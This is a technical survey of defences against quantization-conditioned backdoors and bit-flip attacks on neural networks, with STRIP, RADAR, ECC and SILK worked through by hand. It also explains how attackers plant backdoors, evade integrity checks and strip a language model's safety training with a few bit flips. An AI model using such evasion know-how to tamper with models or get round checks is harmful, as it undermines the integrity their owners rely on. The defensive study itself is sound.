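### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Most defences against quantization-conditioned backdoors, including EFRAP, try to remove the backdoor without establishing whether there is one. In the experiments that led to EFRAP, *Nearest is Not Dearest* reversed the rounding of the 10 per cent of neurons with the largest errors, which lowered the attack success rate to nearly zero. At 4 bits this could also seriously reduce accuracy, so EFRAP chooses the weights more carefully and keeps each layer's activations close to the original.

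Li and colleagues instead repair the model after quantization. Their method adjusts the quantized weights one layer at a time until each layer's output matches the parent's on the same inputs. It needs only a small set of unlabelled images, some of which may even contain the trigger.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, repair the parent model before quantization. They first train a copy to misclassify clean images and take the class it favours most as the attacker's target. Next, they retrain the model so that, on clean images of other classes, the suspected class scores at least 3 below the highest-scoring alternative. A trigger then has to raise that class's score much further to cause a misclassification. Finally, they remove the last-layer inputs whose weights for that class changed most, and retrain briefly to recover accuracy.

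Yang and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 networks with quantization-conditioned backdoors. The table gives attack success rates at 8 bits, in per cent.

| Network | No defence | EFRAP | Li and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.81 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| VGG-16 | 100.00 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.52 | 2.70 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

All three work well here, but none is a test for tampering. The method by Yang and colleagues found the right class in every backdoored model they tried, but a clean model must also have a class that it favours most. EFRAP and the method by Li and colleagues are also poor at removing ordinary backdoors. Across nine such attacks, the average success rate was still 89.41 per cent after EFRAP and 81.42 per cent after the method by Li and colleagues, compared with 0.53 per cent after logit-margin repulsion.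 All three methods need the floating-point parent, so someone who has only a finished integer file cannot use them.

Ma and colleagues suggest a simpler precaution of adding random noise to the parent's weights before quantizing. The results vary, and in a 4-bit test on MobileNetV2, *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 93.31 per cent after adding noise, compared with 1.47 per cent after EFRAP.

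A newer attack on language models gets past defences that change only the rounding. It plants a few extreme weights, which distort the grid of values the quantizer rounds to, presumably by enlarging the step for all the weights that share a scale. According to *ReQOR* (2026), bad behaviour occurred in 68.17 per cent of tests after quantization, compared with 58.67 per cent with added noise and 69.42 per cent with QuantGuard, a defence that adjusts the rounding.

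### How STRIP recognises a triggered input

STRIP examines one input at a time while the model is in use. It relies on typical triggers working on any image, which means the model should keep choosing the attacker's class for a triggered input even when another picture partly covers it.

1. Take the incoming image and make about 20 copies.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean image, for example by averaging the pixels.
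3. Run the copies through the model and record the predicted classes.
4. Compute the entropy of the predictions, which is low when they agree and high when they are spread over many classes.
5. Reject the image if its entropy is below a threshold set with clean images.

If q is the share of copies assigned to a class, the entropy is the sum of −q × log₂ q over all the classes. Here are three possible results for 20 copies:

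| Predictions | Entropy, in bits |
|---|---|
| All 20 in class 0 | 0 |
| 19 in class 0, 1 in class 5 | 0.29 |
| 8 cats, 5 dogs, 4 ships, 3 trucks | 1.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5, STRIP would reject the first two images and accept the third. When the model returns probabilities, the checker can average the entropy of the predictions across the copies. Unlike MNTD, STRIP should not be affected much by coarse int8 outputs in either case, because it only has to distinguish near-certain predictions from scattered ones.

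Ma and colleagues ran STRIP on a ResNet-50 network for CIFAR-10 in three forms. When the backdoor was active in the floating-point network, images with the trigger had much lower entropy than clean images. After the attackers made the backdoor dormant, the entropies of the two groups overlapped. They separated again after int8 quantization reactivated the backdoor. Ma and colleagues plot only this network and say the others follow the same pattern, without giving detection rates.

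Pandey and Ye used STRIP to judge whole networks from clean images alone, and it failed on both of their networks even in floating point. Ma and colleagues instead tested whether STRIP could tell images with the trigger from images without it. The failure in Pandey and Ye's test therefore does not show that STRIP misses triggered inputs, either before or after quantization.

Pandey and Ye also argue that quantization shifts a model's outputs, so a threshold set on the floating-point model may no longer fit. The concern is reasonable, and setting the threshold from the integer model's scores on clean images addresses it. If the threshold is the first percentile of those scores, STRIP will wrongly reject about 1 in 100 clean images, or about 100 a day on a device that processes 10,000.

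STRIP can filter inputs on a running device, but it cannot check a model for backdoors before use unless the tester already has an image that contains the trigger. It also requires about 20 times as much computation per decision. It may miss a source-specific backdoor, because blending images can hide the features of the source class on which the trigger depends. It may also miss the variant by Chen and colleagues that reacts only to a nearly exact copy of the trigger. For example, averaging a white trigger pixel of brightness 1.0 with another image's pixel of brightness 0.3 gives 0.65, which may no longer activate the backdoor.

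### Searching for a trigger without gradients

A checker can also search for the trigger using only forward passes. Two scanners that do this are B3D, which uses the class probabilities a model returns, and AEVA, which needs only the predicted class.

B3D performs trigger inversion, as Neural Cleanse does, but estimates the gradient from queries. The basic method is to move all the mask and pattern values slightly in a random direction, then the same distance in the opposite direction, and compare the losses. Suppose there are only two values, and the loss falls by 2 for each unit increase in the first and rises by 1 for each unit increase in the second. The search has to estimate these slopes from the differences in loss.

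| Direction tried | Measured slope | Slope × direction |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| (+1, −1) | −3 | (−3, +3) |
| Average | | (−2, +1) |

The average recovers both slopes exactly and takes four queries. The search then moves the values in the opposite direction to lower the loss, and starts again.

A real image involves many more values. A 32 × 32 colour image has 1,024 for the mask and 3,072 for the pattern, or 4,096 in total. With 50 random directions per step, the search needs 100 queries per image at each step. Over 1,000 steps and ten classes, this comes to a million forward passes with one image and 32 million with 32 images. If a pass takes 5 milliseconds, the scan takes 83 minutes with one image and 44 hours with 32. At the 6 seconds per image that TensorFlow Lite needed on Ma and colleagues' PC, even the one-image scan would take 69 days.

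The estimate is also poor, because 50 directions cover little of a space with 4,096 dimensions. A step along the estimated direction typically lowers the loss only about a ninth as much as an equal step along the true gradient, so 1,000 steps may not be enough. Treating each 4 × 4 block of pixels as one unit reduces the number of values to 256 and raises that fraction to about two-fifths, but makes the recovered trigger less precise.

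Coarse outputs make the search harder, but not necessarily impossible. Probabilities rounded to steps of 1/256 may not reflect a small change to the pattern, but making larger changes and averaging over many images both help. If a change raises the probability by a tenth of a step on each of 100 images, about ten will cross a rounding boundary, and the average will rise by roughly the right amount. Averaging fails when nearly all the probabilities are so close to 0 that they still round to 0 after the change. The search then has no direction to follow until it tries a pattern large enough to raise some of them above 0.

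AEVA avoids this difficulty because the predicted class does not depend on fine differences in probability, except when rounding produces a tie. It starts with an image that the model already assigns to the target class and blends it towards an image of another class until the prediction changes. Halving the interval eight times locates the boundary to within 1/256 of the distance between the two images. AEVA then makes small random changes at that point to find which directions lead into the target class, and averages the results to estimate the gradient. Finally, it checks whether the changes needed to reach the target class are concentrated in a few pixels, as they tend to be when a small trigger exists.

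The arithmetic shows that int8 outputs do not necessarily stop either scanner, but only a test on backdoored int8 models could show how often the scanners succeed. Both look for a trigger that works on most images, so they will probably miss source-specific backdoors, as Neural Cleanse does. Anyone who has the model file will usually do better by rebuilding a floating-point copy and using real gradients. Searching by queries makes most sense for a sealed device or for compiled code that no converter can read.

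## Checking weights in memory while the model runs

A program that runs a model copies the weights from the file into memory and works from that copy. Hashing the file confirms that the bytes were right before loading, but it cannot detect later changes to the copy, which may stay in memory for weeks.

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) lists several ways to change a model's weights in memory. A rootkit, which is malicious software with the operating system's own privileges, can write to the weights directly. So can compromised firmware, or a malicious device in a port that gives access to memory. Rowhammer can change weights without permission to write to them. DRAM, the main memory of most computers and phones, holds each bit as an electric charge, and a program that accesses one row of cells fast enough can drain charge from neighbouring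 rows until some bits flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) presents the first such attack on the memory of separate graphics cards and describes an earlier one on phones. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) names radiation, ageing chips and voltage lowered to save power as causes of accidental bit flips.

### What one flipped bit does to an int8 weight

In an int8 number, the top bit is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the integer 5 is 00000101. The table shows examples of single-bit flips, using the earlier scale of 0.005.

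| Bit flipped | New integer | Real weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.025 |
| Lowest, worth 1 | 4 | 0.020 |
| Worth 8 | 13 | 0.065 |
| Worth 64 | 69 | 0.345 |
| Top, worth −128 | −123 | −0.615 |

Flipping a weight's lowest bit moves it by one quantization step, as dishonest rounding does, while flipping its top bit moves it by 128 steps, about half its range.

Most random bit flips do little harm. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) cites a test in which 100 random flips lowered a network's accuracy by less than 1 per cent. However, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small int8 language model, each flipping about 3 in 10,000 weight bits at random. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of the trials and reached 6,442 in the worst.

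An attacker who chooses which bits to flip needs very few. Li, Rakin and colleagues report that ten flips cut an int8 ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from about 70 per cent to 0.18 per cent. Rahaman and colleagues found that ten flips lowered the score of an int8 language model with 8 billion parameters from 71 to 27 per cent on a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 per cent. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one flip in the int8 weights of a language model is often enough, though some models took up to seven. Floating-point models are no safer, since Galil and colleagues ruined ResNet-50 and a 30-billion-parameter language model with two flips each.

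The damage is not always obvious. One attack that Rahaman and colleagues repeated is designed to keep the model's text fluent, and it lowered the exam score from 70 to 37 per cent with 160 bit flips. Other attacks have used bit flips to plant backdoors, or to remove a language model's safety training with 5 to 25 flips.

### RADAR's two-bit signatures

RADAR, published in 2021, is simple enough to work through by hand. It relies on the fact that the strongest attack known at the time mostly flipped the top bits of weights. In 100 simulated attacks per network, each flipping ten bits, all 1,000 flips hit a top bit in the small network ResNet-20, as did 913 of 1,000 in ResNet-18. A check that covers only the top bits can therefore be very short.

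Before deployment, the owner prepares the signatures layer by layer:

1. Divide the weights into groups, for example of 512.
2. Interleave the groups, so that weights next to each other in memory fall into different groups.
3. Use a secret key to choose which weights in each group to negate.
4. Add up the group and keep two bits of the sum as its signature.
5. Store the signatures in on-chip memory, which RADAR assumes the attacker cannot change.

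The two bits are:

first bit = (sum ÷ 256, rounded down) mod 2

second bit = (sum ÷ 128, rounded down) mod 2

While the model runs, the device recomputes the signatures as it fetches each layer's weights from DRAM, and compares them with the stored signatures before using the weights.

Take a group of four weights, 5, −3, 20 and −9, without interleaving or a key. Their sum is 13.

| Change | New sum | Signature | Alarm? |
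|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 00 | No |
| 5 to −123 | −115 | 11 | Yes |
| 5 to −123 and 20 to −108 | −243 | 10 | Yes |
| 5 to −123 and −3 to 125 | 13 | 00 | No |
| 5 to 4 | 12 | 00 | No |

In the fourth row, one weight falls by 128 and the other rises by 128, so the changes cancel and the sum stays at 13. Interleaving prevents this by putting neighbouring weights, such as 5 and −3, in different groups. Suppose the next four weights in memory are 14, 7, −30 and 2, and each group takes every second weight. One group is then 5, 20, 14 and −30, and the other is −3, −9, 7 and 2. The same two flips move the first sum from 9 to −119 and the second from −3 to 125. Both signatures change, so the check flags both groups.

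The key helps when both flips still land in one group. If it negates the second weight of the original group, the sum is 5 + 3 + 20 − 9 = 19 before the flips and −123 − 125 + 20 − 9 = −237 after them, so the signature changes from 00 to 10. But the key also makes some pairs cancel, such as two flips in the same direction when it negates only one of the weights. With a random key, any two top-bit flips in one group have an even chance of cancelling, but the attacker cannot tell which pairs will.

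The signature misses most smaller changes, because a change of less than 128 alters it only if the sum crosses a multiple of 128. In a large group, that happens for about half of the flips that change a weight by 64 and about 1 in 128 flips of the lowest bit. Adding a third signature bit, based on the sum divided by 64, catches any single flip that changes a weight by 64. Li, Rakin and colleagues estimate that an attacker who avoids the top bit needs about 30 flips instead of 10 to do the same damage to ResNet-20.

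### Detection, cost and what happens after an alarm

On ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips. An attack goes undetected only if RADAR misses the flips in every affected group, which is much rarer than missing a single flip. In a simulated layer of 512 weights in groups of 32, about one in 100,000 attacks that flipped ten random top bits went undetected.

The signatures for ResNet-18 take 5.6 KB with groups of 512 weights. In a simulation of a processor with eight small Arm cores, checking them added 1.83 per cent to the running time. Good recovery on ResNet-20 required groups of only 8 weights, so its signatures take 8.2 KB and checking them added 5.27 per cent to the running time.

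After an alarm, RADAR sets the whole group of weights to zero and carries on, instead of stopping the device to load a clean copy. Most weights are close to zero, so this does less harm than leaving in a weight that has jumped to −123. The table shows accuracy in per cent for attacks of ten flips, with interleaving.

| Network | Group size | Before the attack | After the attack | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
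| ResNet-20 | 8 | 90.15 | 18.01 | 81.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 90.15 | 18.01 | 61.32 |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 69.79 | 0.18 | 66.33 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 69.79 | 0.18 | 60.69 |

The paper's abstract gives a recovered accuracy above 69 per cent for ResNet-18, which these results do not support. *Crossfire* (2025) adds that zeroing destroys healthy weights too, so it does more harm as the number of flips grows. It also notes that the owner needs test data to measure how well the network has recovered. A device that still has the model file in storage should check the file's hash and reload the affected layer from it.

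Another scheme from 2021, HASHTAG, uses hash signatures. *DeepNcode* (2024) lists a detection rate of 100 per cent for it on ResNet-18, with 1.8 KB of storage and 0.01 per cent more computation.

### The parameters that are not int8

RADAR's signatures cover only the 8-bit weights. An integer-format model also contains a few parameters with more bits, such as the 32-bit biases in a .tflite file and the floating-point normalization weights in a GGUF file. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that flips in these parameters do the most harm. In ResNet-18, one random flip in a high-precision array lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for a flip in the int8 weights.

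The bias of 0.12 from the earlier example shows why. Its scale is 0.00005, so flipping the bit worth 65,536 adds 3.28, which is more than the activation range of 0 to 2.55. Flipping any of the 15 bits above it changes the bias by even more. A single flip in any of the top 16 of the bias's 32 bits can therefore overwhelm the channel's normal signal, whatever the input.

The attacker therefore does not need to search for the best bits or even know the weights. When Abumandour and colleagues could flip exactly the bits they chose, they reduced six image and speech networks and four language models to guessing in 81.5 to 100 per cent of runs. Successful runs took a median of at most 24 flips. The attack also worked on models whose owners kept fine-tuning them.

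They did not test it against RADAR, but a checksum over the int8 weights cannot detect a change to a bias. Checking the biases as well should take little memory. Once the converter has folded in the normalization layers, ResNet-18 has about 4,800 biases in its convolutional layers. These take up 19 KB, little enough for many devices to keep a second copy in protected memory. The check should also cover scales and zero points.

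### Repairing weights and testing the whole model

Error-correcting codes can locate and repair bit flips as well as detect them. They add parity bits, which are computed from the data. SANAI stores these in the lowest bits of the network's less sensitive layers, so they take no extra memory, and hides them with a secret key.

One version protects the top four bits of each weight in groups of 24 weights, and can repair up to four flips per group. The key also decides which weights are grouped together, as RADAR's interleaving does. Rahaman and colleagues made 500 chosen flips in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. When they grouped adjacent weights, 22 groups had more than four flips and could not be repaired, and accuracy was 10.1 per cent. With groups scattered by the key, no group had more than three flips, and accuracy returned to 94.9 per cent. On ImageNet, the defence repaired every protected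 group, but accuracy stayed at 1.5 per cent because only a tenth of the weights were protected and the attack had also damaged the rest.

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks a language model by running it instead of adding up its weights. After each answer, and before the user sees it, the model processes a fixed test input of about 200 tokens, like those described earlier, and the program compares the last layer's output with a stored copy. This detected more than 94 per cent of single bit flips and nearly all attacks that flipped several bits, and it added 1 to 7.7 per cent to the running time. Because the whole model runs, the test can also detect flips in biases, normalization weights and caches. The program can recover the original values of up to 50 damaged weights per layer by using extra stored data equal to 1.9 to 5 per cent of the model's memory.

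Monitoring the hardware has been less reliable for language models than for vision models. *BARE-AI* (2026) uses performance counters built into the chip and reports detection accuracy of up to 98 per cent for vision models but 74 to 95 per cent for language models, with about 10 per cent more delay.

Some software uses a checksum to check a layer's arithmetic, but this can miss changes to the weights. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes a version in which the program adds up the inputs, multiplies the total by the weights and compares the result with the sum of the outputs. With inputs of 2 and 3 and a weight of 5, the outputs are 10 and 15, and both sides equal 25. If an attacker changes the weight to −123, the outputs are −246 and −369, and both sides equal −615. The check still passes because both sides use the altered weight. To catch the change, the program would need a sum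 of the weights that was saved before the attack.

### Short checksums and cryptographic tags

A longer signature makes a tampered group of weights less likely to pass the check by chance. The table compares three checks for ResNet-18, with one signature per group of 512 weights. A CRC is a common checksum for finding transmission errors. The last column gives the chance that a group passes after someone replaces its weights with random values.

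| Check | Bits per group | Storage | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 2 | 5.6 KB | 1 in 4 |
| CRC-13 | 13 | 36.4 KB | 1 in 8,192 |
| SHA-256 | 256 | about 730 KB | negligible |

The CRC added 9.7 per cent to the running time in RADAR's simulation, about five times as much as RADAR itself. One SHA-256 hash for the whole model would need only 32 bytes, but the device would have to read every weight before comparing the hash, and a bit could still flip between that check and the next use of the weights.

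How strong the check must be depends on the attacker. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing a language model's cache of earlier computations, which is not covered by checks on the weights. It argues that a fast non-cryptographic hash is enough because bit flips change only a few bits. This is reasonable for Rowhammer, where the attacker can flip only weak bits, but not for a rootkit, which can write any values, including ones chosen to leave a non-cryptographic hash such as a CRC unchanged.

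Against that kind of attacker, a device can use a message authentication code, a tag computed from the data and a secret key. The tags can stay in ordinary memory because nobody can forge one without the key. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) hides part of such a check in the lowest bits of 4-bit or 8-bit weights. For 4-bit weights, each 256-byte unit contains a 36-bit check, and every 8 KB ends with a 128-bit tag. The chip can begin computing with a unit once that unit and the next have passed their checks, but it holds back the results until the tag matches. In simulations with a small language model, this method added 0.41 per cent to the time for reading the weights, compared with 1.95 per cent for ordinary tags.

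Like EFRAP, hiding checks in the weights conflicts with re-derivation. With SANAI, an owner can re-derive the file before adding the parity. SILK uses a secret key to add its checks during quantization, so an outsider cannot repeat the process.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) does a similar job in hardware for everything in memory, including biases. On NVIDIA workstation cards, it appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data (16 int8 weights). It can correct one flipped bit in each block and detect two, but three flipped bits can cause a wrong correction that goes undetected.

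NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer on its cards, and ECC stopped the early attacks because they produced few bit flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that produces far more. With ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of card. In the memory tested, 387 blocks had two flips and 2 blocks had three. With ECC on, one card had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error disabled the card until it was reset. The card also kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double flip, long enough for a program to use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues used these weaknesses to take over a system with ECC enabled.

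ECC is still worth turning on because it corrects single-bit flips, which make up nearly all flips. The card also counts the errors it corrects, and any user can read the count, so a sudden rise can serve as a warning. But ECC does not defend against a rootkit, because the memory computes a new code for any data that software writes.

The new attack also weakens one argument for checking weights less often. Tahmasivand and colleagues considered longer intervals between checks safe, partly because an earlier attack needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce one effective bit flip. On the A6000 card, Lin and colleagues' attack produced about 7,000 times as many flips as the first GPU attack.

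### Microcontrollers, phones and GPUs

All the software checks above fail if the attacker can switch them off or replace the stored signatures. Trusted hardware keeps the check, or at least its key, out of the attacker's reach. The simplest kind is a root of trust, a protected part of the chip that verifies the model when it loads. Qi and colleagues point out that this loading check does not guarantee that the weights stay intact during use.

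On a microcontroller, a small network may fit in the chip's own flash memory or ROM. Rowhammer affects DRAM, so it cannot reach those weights. Someone with physical access to the device can still try to cause errors by disturbing its power supply. A device without spare processing time may be able to check its weights only occasionally.

On a phone, the weights usually sit in DRAM that other apps share. Many phone processors have a trusted execution environment, which runs separately from the main operating system. A checking program there could keep its key and signatures safe even from a rootkit in Android. However, app developers usually cannot install their own code in the trusted environment, and a weight could still change after the check.

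GPUs have the most memory to check, but workstation and data-centre cards can do part of the checking with ECC. Some data-centre cards also offer confidential computing, which prevents the host's operating system from accessing the GPU's memory. This helps against a rootkit on the host but not against bits that flip inside the memory. Keyed checks on every read, as in SILK, would need new circuits in the chip.

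### Altered code with intact weights

Protecting the parameters, even perfectly, does not protect the program that uses them. Compilers such as TVM produce machine code that sits in memory along with the weights. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, Chen, Liu and colleagues flipped bits in that code and left the weights unchanged.

On average, each of the 16 compiled models had 16,599 bits that could each ruin it if flipped. In real Rowhammer attacks on nine models, it took an average of 1.4 flips to ruin a model. The three quantized models took 1.4 to 1.6 flips, so quantization hardly helped. The accuracy of a quantized ResNet-50 on ten classes fell from 86.9 to 9.6 per cent.

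In one case, the code divided a layer's work among threads and compared each thread's number with a limit, so that surplus threads would stop. One flipped bit made the comparison instruction read a different value, which was always above the limit. Every thread then skipped its work, and the layer's output was wrong. RADAR's signatures would all have matched, because every weight was still correct.

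The attacker needs to know the network's structure but not its weights, because many of the vulnerable bits are in the same place in any model compiled from that structure. Models run by an interpreter may be exposed too, since Abumandour and colleagues list an attack, FrameFlip, that targets code in shared libraries.

A device could hash the compiled code far more often than the weights because the code is much smaller. One compiled ResNet-50 had 39 KB of code, compared with about 23.5 MB for the network's weights at 8 bits. The hashing program should run outside the compiled model, since Chen, Liu and colleagues warn that a check compiled into the same file can become a target. *Bitshield Defending Against Bit Flip Attacks on DNN Executables*, also from NDSS 2025, proposes what it describes as the first defence designed for compiled models.
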